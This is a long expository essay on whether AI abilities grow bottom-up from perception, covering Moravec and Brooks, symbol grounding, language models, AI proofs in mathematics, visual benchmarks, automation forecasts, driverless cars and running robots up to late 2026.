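Moravec and Brooks agreed that intelligence should grow from the bottom up, but they disagreed about what the bottom layer should contain. Moravec wanted detailed maps, which Brooks had also worked on before he changed his mind. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks*, in 1984 Brooks was working out how robots could allow for errors in their own movements when they updated a map.

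By 1991 Brooks thought that a robot could not obtain a complete model of its surroundings and did not need one to behave competently. He claimed that Allen had performed better than the Cart at comparable tasks with much less computation, even allowing for their different sensors. The difference in sensors is important because Allen's sonar measured distance directly, whereas the Cart's computer had to work it out from pictures.

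In the interview *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, Brooks recalled that his first robot ran on a tiny onboard processor, while other robots computed for 15 minutes between moves. According to his 1990 paper, however, a separate computer ran the program for that first robot, Allen. Later robots described in the paper better show how little computation a robot can need. Tom and Jerry, two identical toy cars, avoided obstacles and chased moving objects using a single chip with 256 logic gates. Squirt, a 50-gram robot that hid in dark corners and crept out towards noises, needed only 1,300 bytes of code.

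Moravec needed far more computing power because he wanted a robot to work for months without getting lost. In the 1980s his laboratory divided the robot's surroundings into a grid and collected evidence about whether each cell was empty or occupied. Flat maps made with sonar could guide a robot around office corridors for days, but different places often looked alike on them, and the robots missed obstacles above or below the level of the scan. Moravec estimated that three-dimensional maps would contain a thousand times as much information. In 1992 he found ways to reduce the computation they required about a hundredfold, and by 1996 his test program could map a room to within centimetres. The program needed 1,000 MIPS to process about one view per second.

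Brooks still used maps of a kind. Critics read his best-known paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, also published in 1991, as a ban on any internal picture of the world. Brooks answered that he had rejected only the traditional kind, and that a layer could store whatever partial information it needed. His group's robot Toto had a map that no central program read. It gave each landmark it detected a small network of its own and linked the networks of neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button for a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through the links, and the robot followed it back.

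Later products supported Moravec's view of maps. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, eventually gave its Roombas maps. But Brooks's robots were good evidence that simple insect-like behaviour takes very little computing.

### Symbols defined by other symbols

Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon stated the top-down view most clearly in 1976, when they proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis. They held that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence, and that anything generally intelligent must be such a machine. On this view, perception delivers symbols to the reasoning program, which can handle them the same way wherever they came from. Reasoning therefore doesn't depend on having a body, though one might be useful.

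In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that this view doesn't explain how symbols get their meaning. He called this the symbol grounding problem. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A program that has only symbols seems to be in the same position.

Harnad's solution was to connect a basic set of words to the ability to recognise the things they name, and to build the other words from these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes". Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the basic categories from sensory data. His requirement is much weaker than Brooks's, since only some words need a direct connection to the senses.

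Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to write down common sense by hand, tested the top-down view. Brooks called it "totally disembodied". He agreed with Brian Cantwell Smith that the project had spent its early years looking for a more primitive level of knowledge than its builders first thought necessary. A sentence about paying for a meal, for instance, relies on others about money, ownership and hunger, which rely on still others. Brooks and Smith expected this search to continue until the system had some form of body.

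Lenat hoped that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would be able to learn by reading. By the time he died in 2023, it contained tens of millions of hand-written statements and rules but had not reached that point. For most of that time, its slow progress seemed to support Brooks.

### Common sense from text

Language models then learned from text, without Lenat's hand-written knowledge base or Brooks's robot body. Some information about what happens to dropped glass helps a model predict what follows "she dropped the glass on the stone floor". Making such predictions across a very large amount of text requires broad knowledge of objects, people and events.

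A modern language model would not prescribe an antibiotic for Moravec's broken bicycle, and models did well on most kinds of *CogToM* task about other people's beliefs and feelings. Many leading models now train on pictures as well as text, so the best evidence on whether reasoning needs perception comes from models trained on text alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, is one of these, and it solved about 80 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest for school students.

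Language was an especially unlikely place for such a success. In 1948 Alan Turing discussed which abilities a machine without a body might acquire. As Brooks recounts, Turing thought learning languages seemed "to depend rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". He recommended games and codebreaking because they need little contact with the outside world. Brooks took this as early support for his own view. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that Brooks recently returned to Turing's ideas in a post that included the full text of his 2011 paper, *The Case for Embodied Intelligence*.

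In the 1990s, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots*. He accepted the aim of studying complete agents in real environments but argued that the environment could be software, such as an operating system or a database. A program that deletes a file changes something real and can observe the result. Software experiments are also cheaper than experiments with robots, and they let researchers avoid physical problems that Etzioni considered peripheral.

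Brooks treated direct contact with the world and having a body as separate ideas, but he insisted on both. Etzioni's proposal keeps only the direct contact. Today's AI agents work this way when they write a program, run it and use the error messages to correct it. A machine with access only to a computer can therefore get some of what a body was supposed to provide, such as immediate feedback and surprises that nobody planned.

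A critic could still say that a language model doesn't understand the words it uses. Harnad's problem is about meaning, and no test score settles it. But a forecast of which abilities machines will acquire first is about what they can do. Brooks wrote that without ongoing perception of the world, "everything is random symbols" for an agent. If so, a machine trained only on text should fail any question that requires knowledge of how things behave, but language models answer many such questions correctly.

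### Borrowed grounding

A defender of Moravec and Brooks can reasonably reply that people with bodies wrote the text language models are trained on. For example, someone let a wet plate slip and then wrote that wet plates are slippery, and the model learned this from the text. On this account, language models do have grounding, but only through the writers' physical experience.

Text also contains bodily experience that writers did not intend to record. Brooks cited the philosopher Mark Johnson, who argued that much of language consists of metaphors drawn from physical experience. For example, people say that prices rise and that they grasp an idea. A model can learn from many such sentences that "more" goes with "up", even though it has never piled up objects.

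This reply may well explain why text works as a substitute for a body. It also partly answers Harnad's dictionary example. A dictionary contains only definitions, whereas ordinary text describes particular events, and the relations between its words partly match the relations between the things described. Learning from text is therefore more feasible than the example suggests.

But the reply doesn't support the predicted order. If machines can use knowledge that people gained through their bodies, no machine has to gain it again before it can reason, just as a traveller can use a map of a country that someone else surveyed. Moravec expected robots to collect the experience and then pass it on to other programs. People had already written down a great deal of it, and he underestimated how much a machine could learn from their records.

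The bottom-up order still holds if it includes the people who wrote the text that machines learned from, because animals moved long before people spoke and wrote. But this doesn't help someone decide what to build next, since humans already provide the earlier stages.

The idea of borrowed grounding can be tested. If it is right, models that learn only from text should be weakest where people's experience is richest and their descriptions are poorest, as with bodily movement. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 words. The ratings included how pleasant a word is, how strongly people experience the thing it names by sight or touch, and which parts of the body they use with it. The models agreed with people most on qualities unrelated to the senses, less on sensory ones, and least on those related to movement. Models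 that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual qualities.

These results fit the prediction, but the study used models that are now several generations old, and it measured something narrower than reasoning. A model could misjudge how much people associate a word with their feet and yet correctly work out whether a ladder will reach a window.

### People who have never seen or walked

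People born blind are a useful comparison because they also learn about some things only through what others tell them. In their 1985 book *Language and Experience*, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who learned words such as "look" and "see" at a young age. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds raised their faces. For her, looking meant exploring by touch, but she understood that other people could see from a distance. She learned that physical objects have colours, while ideas don't, and that she had to ask a sighted person what colour an object was.

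Her knowledge of colour was borrowed in the same sense as a language model's, but her knowledge of "look" was not, because she had connected the word to her hands. The case therefore counts against the claim that vision in particular must come first, though it fits Harnad's proposal that words with a sensory basis support the words without one.

Similarly, some children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that weakens the muscles, never crawl or walk, but the disease typically leaves their intelligence unaffected. If reasoning had to be built on walking or skilled use of the hands, these children would have great trouble with it. This is a problem for Moravec's claim about mobility if he meant it to apply to each individual. He could reply that he was describing how a species evolves, and that these children inherited brains from ancestors who walked.

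That reply is reasonable, and it makes human cases less decisive than they look. A child who can't see or walk still hears, feels warmth and pressure, and gets responses from other people. The child also has a brain that evolution shaped for perception and movement. Nobody has grown up without any senses and learned to reason, so human cases can't show that reasoning is possible without perception.

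Evidence that ordinary human thought relies on the body similarly has limited bearing on machines. Phil Agre and David Chapman argued in 1986 that abstract reasoning emerges from concrete activity. On his website Meaningness, Chapman pairs their paper with a 2015 review that found growing experimental support for a strong link between thought and bodily activity. This may be true of people, but it would restrict machines only if they had no other way to acquire the same abilities, and language models have already acquired many of them in another way.

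Language models show that a machine can reason broadly without first having a robot body. But their training text is full of perceptual knowledge, so that knowledge may still be necessary. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on text alone and one on the same text plus video or recordings of robots. If the second model did better only on questions about physical things, perception would seem to be just another subject to learn. If it also did better at law or algebra, Moravec and Brooks would have been right that perception supports reasoning in general, but wrong that a machine has to start with it.

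## When machines mastered perception, language and mathematics

Moravec and Brooks expected machines to become good at perception before they could reason broadly, and outside robotics that is roughly what happened. By 2012 a neural network could usually name the main object in a photograph. Chatbots that could discuss almost any subject arrived about ten years later, and in 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Machines could do narrow reasoning, such as playing chess, before any of this.

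| Date | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | Chess | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ |
| Autumn 2012 | Naming objects in photographs | AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%; the runner-up's was 26.2% |
| March 2016 | Go | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4 games to 1 |
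| May 2020 | Writing | Readers told short news articles by OpenAI's GPT-3 from human ones 52% of the time; guessing would give 50% |
| November 2022 | Conversation | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| July 2025 | Mathematical Olympiad | Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal |
| July 2026 | Mathematical Olympiad | Systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored full marks |
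| November 2026 | Research mathematics | Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis |
| December 2026 | Research mathematics | Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample |

### From chess to conversation

Like the game programs of the 1950s, Deep Blue relied on heuristic search. Chess masters helped its programmers tune its rules for scoring positions, but nobody could write similar rules for interpreting photographs.

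In the ImageNet contest, a program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and got five guesses at each. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained their network, AlexNet, on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for computer games. They wrote no rules about what a leopard or a lorry looks like. By 2015 the best network's error rate had fallen to 3.6 percent. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy had got 5.1 percent wrong when he took the test himself after practising.

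That comparison makes the machines look better than they are. The categories include about 120 breeds of dog, which most people never learn to tell apart. Naming the main object in a photograph is also a small part of seeing, since it doesn't require knowing how far away the object is or which way it faces.

Go players choose among about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and programmers never found good rules for judging who was ahead. AlphaGo's designers used neural networks similar to AlexNet, which processed the board much as AlexNet processed a photograph. The networks learned from records of human games and then from games that AlphaGo played against itself. Within four years of AlexNet, a technique that had worked for perception helped a machine win at a game of reasoning. AlphaGo needed far more practice than a person does. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues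 (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, estimated that it had played about 100 million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

GPT-3, a language model trained on a few hundred billion words, acquired its abilities in nearly the opposite order from the computers of the 1950s. It could write a news article that readers thought a person had written, but it got only about 29 percent of two-digit multiplications right. OpenAI trained later versions on people's ratings of their answers, which led to ChatGPT. Machines didn't begin to reason broadly on an exact date, but 2022 is a reasonable choice for when the public could first see them attempt it.

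### Olympiads and open problems

Olympiad contestants have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28, enough for a silver medal. But people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the contestants' time limit and solved five of the six. In July 2026, AFP reported two perfect scores.

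The people who set an olympiad problem know that a strong student can solve it in a few hours, but research mathematicians have no such assurance about the problems they work on. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers grow. A known formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of that number.

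In October 2026 an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it limits the same error less tightly. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had worked out how the proof works, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs.

On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in an easier setting and then moved the search to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from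 the definitions and earlier results. The next day the two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof. The code also proves a more general version of the hypothesis.

Nobody can yet read the proof in the ordinary sense. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it unreadable. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why.

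Claude's next result concerned the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) introduces the problem through the finite case. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation over the complex numbers keeps at least one line through the origin in place, though it may stretch or rotate points along that line. Mathematicians use such lines to break a complicated transformation into simpler pieces. They had long wanted to know whether every transformation of a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles, also keeps some similar part of the space in place. On 2 December Anthropic published a transformation, found by an internal version of Claude, that keeps no such part in place.

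Other mathematicians had already built counterexamples in Banach spaces, where vectors have lengths but not necessarily angles between them. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself confirmed that the new proof covers Hilbert spaces and ran it successfully through three independent checking programs.

Alpöge chose the direction of the search for the Riemann proof. Anthropic's researchers credited the model with the December result, and their own part was to read it, confirm it and improve the presentation. Human mathematicians had posed both questions long before.

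### Perception is still uneven

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) showed that the best models, which could do research mathematics, had not mastered visual perception. A believer in the bottom-up route would expect perception to come first. One of the paper's questions shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Several companies' models got it wrong.

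Kelly and colleagues at Google began with AI blunders that people had shared on social media. They assembled 500 trial questions from these and other collections of mistakes, and used them to distinguish 23 basic abilities, such as counting objects, identifying colours and following a rule for rearranging symbols. They then wrote new questions for each ability. Each question had to be simple, require no expertise, and make a model look absurd for getting it wrong. At least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to have answered it wrongly at least once in four attempts in May or June 2026.

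The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8 percent of families on average.

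The strict rule lowers any score, so the drop should be compared with the one random mistakes would cause. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get sixteen answers right in a row only about 61 percent of the time. The leading models did much better, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in particular questions that they kept getting wrong, while they almost never made mistakes on the rest.

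Those questions were mostly about pictures. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73 percent of wrong answers to visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less on these than on text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that mistakes about position, direction or a path through the picture made up 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23 percent. It also reports that 316 of the 544 questions, or 58 percent, include a picture, so visual mistakes would have been common even if pictures were no harder than text. Allowing for that, a question with a picture produced wrong answers at least about twice as often as one without.

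The scores don't follow mathematical ability closely. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4 percent of the families, the highest share, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 percent, although its maker, Anthropic, had a part in both the Riemann proof and the December counterexample.

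The exam does not show that people see better than these models. Faisal also reports that Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four human raters answered correctly, and the raters still averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. The best models scored higher. To compare reliability, the raters would also have to answer sixteen questions in a row, and people make counting mistakes too when they are bored.

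Narayanan's objection about selection also applies here. Kelly and colleagues deliberately collected tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so their exam can't measure how common such tasks are. But text and picture questions alike were included only if a model got them wrong in the spring. By November most of the remaining mistakes were visual, which suggests that newer models had improved less at seeing than at handling words and symbols.

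Two other tests support the same conclusion, with lower scores. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides visual perception into 21 abilities, including tracking objects and judging space. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, all eight models had failed the same 461 of the 2,876 questions on each of three attempts. Even with GPT-6 Astra included, the best score for recognising the content of text in pictures was 45.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra was better overall and came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities, but it scored lower than the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour.

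*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at 522 visual tasks. Misperceiving plainly visible features, such as an object's size or the way it faced, caused 53 percent of the failures. Wrong guesses about things the picture implied but didn't show, such as hidden quantities, caused another 41 percent, and faulty abstract reasoning caused only 5 percent. Although a test of vision will naturally expose more visual mistakes than logical ones, these tasks also required models to draw conclusions from what they saw, and the models that failed had usually started from the wrong facts.

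Whether perception came first therefore depends on the level of performance. Machines could usefully process photographs years before they could make much progress on olympiad problems, which supports the bottom-up route. Yet they solved famous open problems in mathematics before they could reliably count objects in a picture. Moravec had expected reasoning to come after perception, which would supply it with dependable facts about the world, but mathematical reasoning didn't need perception for this because its facts were already written down.

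### What researchers expected in 2016

Others shared Moravec's expectation that machines would master physical skills before advanced reasoning. In May and June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo's victory, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences in 2015. They invited 1,634 people and got answers from 352. Among other things, they asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks.

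Grace and colleagues gave each task to a random group of respondents. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI could do the task by a given year, and others estimated the year by which that chance would reach a given level. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported when the average reached 50 percent.

| Task | Standard | Years from 2016 | Year |
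|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | As well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Write simple programs | Efficient, readable code for a task such as sorting a list | 8.2 | 2024 |
| Write a school history essay | High grades | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Run 5 km through a city on two legs | Faster than the fastest human runners | 11.8 | 2028 |
| Putnam mathematics competition | As well as the best human entrants | 33.8 | 2050 |
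| Mathematical research | Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, without help, and choose what to prove | 43.4 | 2059 |

The respondents expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American university students. The forecast date for laundry, 2022, passed without a robot that could fold as fast as a shop employee. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam papers, on which the best human score was 90. The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late. The forecast date for the city race has not yet arrived.

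The research milestone is harder to score. The two proofs of late 2026 settled questions far harder than those a typical paper in a top journal has to answer, 33 years before the forecast date. But the milestone also required AI to work without help and to choose the theorems itself. Alpöge guided the Riemann work, and both questions were already famous. A strict judge would say that AI has met the standard for difficulty but has not yet shown that it can pick good problems on its own. Even so, the forecast would look accurate only if AI took decades more to meet that one remaining condition.

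The respondents' forecasts were more accurate for language and code. Chatbots could write a passable school essay by about 2023, and OpenAI's Codex could write simple sorting programs in 2021, both three years earlier than forecast. The forecast dates were far too late for advanced mathematics and too early for laundry.

A date given a 50 percent chance should prove too early about half the time, so one late laundry robot would mean little by itself. The standards also differed, since the laundry robot only had to match an average employee, while the Putnam program had to match the best students in the contest. That makes the mathematics task harder by definition and probably explains part of the expected gap. But it doesn't explain why the predicted order was wrong, because machines met the harder standard first.

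The respondents may have been too far from robotics to know how difficult laundry is. Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their sample represented machine learning, not AI as a whole. They compared it with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, in which roboticists and AI experts gave similar dates for human-level AI overall, but they warned that the two groups might still disagree about other things.

The forecasts for mathematics and for the respondents' own profession are harder to excuse in this way. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to take over particular jobs, and reported the answers by the region where respondents had studied. Those who had studied in North America expected it to take about 11 years for truck drivers, 20 for shop assistants, 41 for surgeons and 124 for AI researchers. Those who had studied in Europe and Asia gave shorter times for AI researchers,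 but still at least 80 years, and also put them last. Moravec had been closer on this point in 1991, when he allowed for reasoning programs separately becoming superhuman while robots were still learning household chores.

### Which jobs would go first

The best-known ranking of jobs by their exposure to computers has much the same order. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American workers had jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand, according to whether computers could do all the work. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and used it to score 702 occupations. The model used nine features of each job that they expected to be hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality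 and persuasion.

Erdil made an almost opposite forecast in December 2024. He expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science first, along with software engineering, art that needs no manual skill, and parts of senior management. He expected car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to resist automation for longer. He did not include teachers and pharmacists in this group because, although they work in person, their work requires little manual skill.

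| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability of automation | Erdil's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Car mechanics | 59% | Later |
| Plumbers | 35% | Later |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% | Earlier |
| Application software developers | 4.2% | Earlier |
| Writers | 3.8% | Earlier |
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.4% | Later (surgeons) |

Frey and Osborne gave percentages rather than dates, but they expected computers to replace workers in transport, offices and factories first. Progress would then slow while engineers struggled with perception and manual work, including repairs. Science, engineering and the arts would come last.

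By late 2026 AI had settled some of the hardest questions in mathematics and wrote essays and programs fluently, but no robot could do a plumber's or a mechanic's job. Frey and Osborne had therefore ranked these occupations in the wrong order, though much of the office work they considered vulnerable suits language models. Both forecasts placed surgeons among the occupations to be automated late, so surgery doesn't help us choose between them.

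Erdil's forecast has held up so far, with two qualifications. He made it when language models were already writing code and a few months after Google DeepMind's silver-medal score, so his task was much easier than it would have been in 2013. He also predicted that AI would partly or fully take over certain tasks, not that people would lose their jobs. He expected AI to make managers more productive without replacing them, partly for legal and social reasons. Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis fits that description too, since Claude did much of the mathematics and a mathematician still directed it.

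Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, blames mistakes like Frey and Osborne's on a habit of picturing future AI as a better version of present AI. Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers can do depends on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. Deep learning soon made that false. Economists then described AI as a machine for making predictions, which described the systems of the mid-2010s well but ChatGPT poorly. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text.

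The same habit probably misled the survey respondents. In 2016 the field's recent successes were in images, speech and games, so folding a shirt may have looked like a small step from recognising one, and proving theorems may have seemed unrelated to that work.

Frey and Osborne were partly right in that passage. They added that computers do best when success can be measured and easily checked. Erdil accepts that this still matters, because it gives developers a way to reward a model during training. Mathematics meets this condition unusually well, as Lean's check of the Riemann proof showed. If Frey and Osborne had applied this criterion to mathematicians, they might have put the chance of automation higher than 4.7 percent.

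Erdil's alternative is to reason from first principles, meaning from the brain's computing power, the supply of training data and the difficulty of telling a model whether it has succeeded. He thinks extrapolation works better for tasks AI can already do tolerably, and first principles for those it can't yet do. Reasoning this way, he disagreed with a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, who treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would be hard for language models. Erdil doubts that evolution gave people especially efficient methods for science, so he took the same need as a sign that a task was exposed to automation, and AI's results in mathematics in 2026 support his view.

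But reasoning from first principles can give the wrong order. Moravec reasoned this way too, and he expected universal robots before machines that could reason about everyday life. Erdil's argument differs mainly in its attention to training data, and he made it after seeing ChatGPT.

Erdil's warning about extrapolation also applies to robots. In March 2025 he wrote that robotics lacked good benchmarks, and that existing systems would do very badly even if such benchmarks existed. He thought it would be a mistake to extrapolate from such scores in a straight line and conclude that capable robots were decades or even centuries away, because benchmark scores in other fields had stayed low for years and then risen quickly.

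## What robots could do with their bodies by late 2026

Robots improved quickly after Erdil's warning, but much more at some physical skills than at others. By late 2026, driverless cars crashed less often on city streets than human drivers did, and two-legged robots had beaten human running records. Robot hands could do chores that had seemed years away, though in a well-known test they failed almost half the time.

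A car should touch only the road and a running robot only the ground, but dexterous manipulation requires touching objects that may bend, slip or break. In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, Gordon (2025) reported a talk by Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI. Pathak showed a video of a robot skipping down a pavement and pointed out that it interacted only with the ground. He said that a person picking up a bottle or climbing stairs uses vision to keep correcting the movement.

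### Driving

Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars drive without human supervision, but only under certain conditions.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's crashes in those four cities from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The raw reports were not comparable because companies had to report minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore counted only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, which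 makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower. Waymo's real advantage may be larger, since many people don't report crashes even when they should.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent above the human rate, though that figure is based on few miles. Overall, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent below the human rate.

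Waymo's own, more recent analysis covers more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The first figure is almost the same as the institute's. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the older data come partly from a different machine. He also objected to calling the cars autonomous, because remote staff help them when they have trouble.

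By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It had also begun carrying passengers on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. Another car separately tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway rides in every state. It had already suspended them once that year, after similar incidents in May, but its corrections had not solved the problem.

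Waymo said that there were no injuries or collisions, so these mistakes would not show up in crash statistics. They may have come from a lack of common sense rather than from poor perception or steering. The car that tried to pass the patrol vehicles had presumably detected them, but it may not have understood, as a human driver would have, that the police wanted everyone to stay behind. In 1991, Moravec had grouped common sense with perception and movement as hard for machines.

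### Walking and running

Most two-legged robots now learn to walk by trial and error in simulation. Engineers build a computer model of the robot, including each part's weight and each motor's strength. A neural network called the control policy receives the simulated joint angles and body tilt many times a second and returns a command for each motor. The simulator then calculates how the body moves.

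A scoring rule rewards the policy for moving at the requested speed and penalizes it for falling or wasting energy. At first the simulated robot falls over almost immediately. The training program adjusts the policy's network to make commands that led to higher scores more likely. It trains with thousands of simulated robots at once, so together they can accumulate years of practice in hours or days.

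No simulation matches the real robot exactly, so engineers vary the simulated floor friction, body weight and motor strength from one attempt to the next. A policy that works across all these variations will often work on the real robot too.

Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas, said in AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026) that most modern humanoid robots use learned controllers of this kind. Engineers had to design the controllers for earlier humanoids by hand. An early success for learned controllers was Cassie, a pair of robot legs that ran 5 kilometres outdoors in 2021. Jonathan Hurst, who helped build it, believes it was the first two-legged robot to control its running outdoors with a policy learned from rewards.

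In April 2026 a robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese phone company Honor, ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. The winning robot the year before took two hours and 40 minutes. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who also worked on Cassie, said in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that the basic method of walking had not advanced. He credited the improvement to engineering and investment. Honor, for instance, cooled Lightning's motors with circulating liquid, because motors strong enough for a sprint overheat on a long run.

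In August, Beijing held its second World Humanoid Robot Games, with 2,056 robots. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) lists four results that beat human records.

| Event | Best robot | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 seconds | 9.58 seconds |
| 400 metres | 38.15 seconds | 43.03 seconds |
| 1,500 metres | 2 minutes 21.6 seconds | 3 minutes 26 seconds |
| High jump | 2.88 metres, standing | 2.45 metres, with a run-up |

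A year earlier, the best robot ran 1,500 metres in 6 minutes and 34 seconds, according to Quartz's *China’s robot Olympics just ended*. The winning speed therefore nearly tripled in a year.

Respondents to the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues expected a robot to beat the fastest humans in a 5-kilometre city race in 2028. In the half marathon, Lightning averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, faster than any person has run that distance, so it reached the necessary speed about two years early. A strict reading of the forecast might also require the robot to find its own way through the streets, which the half marathon did not test. Only 38 percent of the entries ran without a remote pilot, all of them ran on a course their teams had rehearsed, and support crews followed behind. Lightning hit a barricade and fell, and its handlers stood it back up.

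The fastest robots could do little besides sprint. Scott Walter, who studies robotics companies for an investment fund, told Live Science that designers had removed the sprinters' hands and wrists to save weight. The robots could not pass a relay baton or stop without crashing. Walter still considered locomotion "mostly solved".

Brooks called the half marathon "a stupid publicity stunt". He thinks people mistake performance for competence. Someone who runs a half marathon can almost certainly also cross a busy street and step around a child, so people assume the same of a robot. Brooks would have been impressed by a robot that ran safely in a crowd, but he said robots were nowhere near doing that.

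Robot soccer is a small step in that direction, since the players have to move among each other. Fifty-five humanoid teams entered the 2026 RoboCup, an annual robot soccer tournament. Biswas said that new models fall less and no longer need people following them around. Each year the tournament's trustees play against the robots. The trustees used to win easily, and Biswas said only that winning is becoming "less easy".

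Legs matter less for useful work than the races suggest. Biswas said that a humanoid is rarely the best robot for a job. A robot that only has to pick up a block and put it somewhere else does better on wheels, which keep it stable and leave fewer joints to control. Above all, it needs a good arm and hand.

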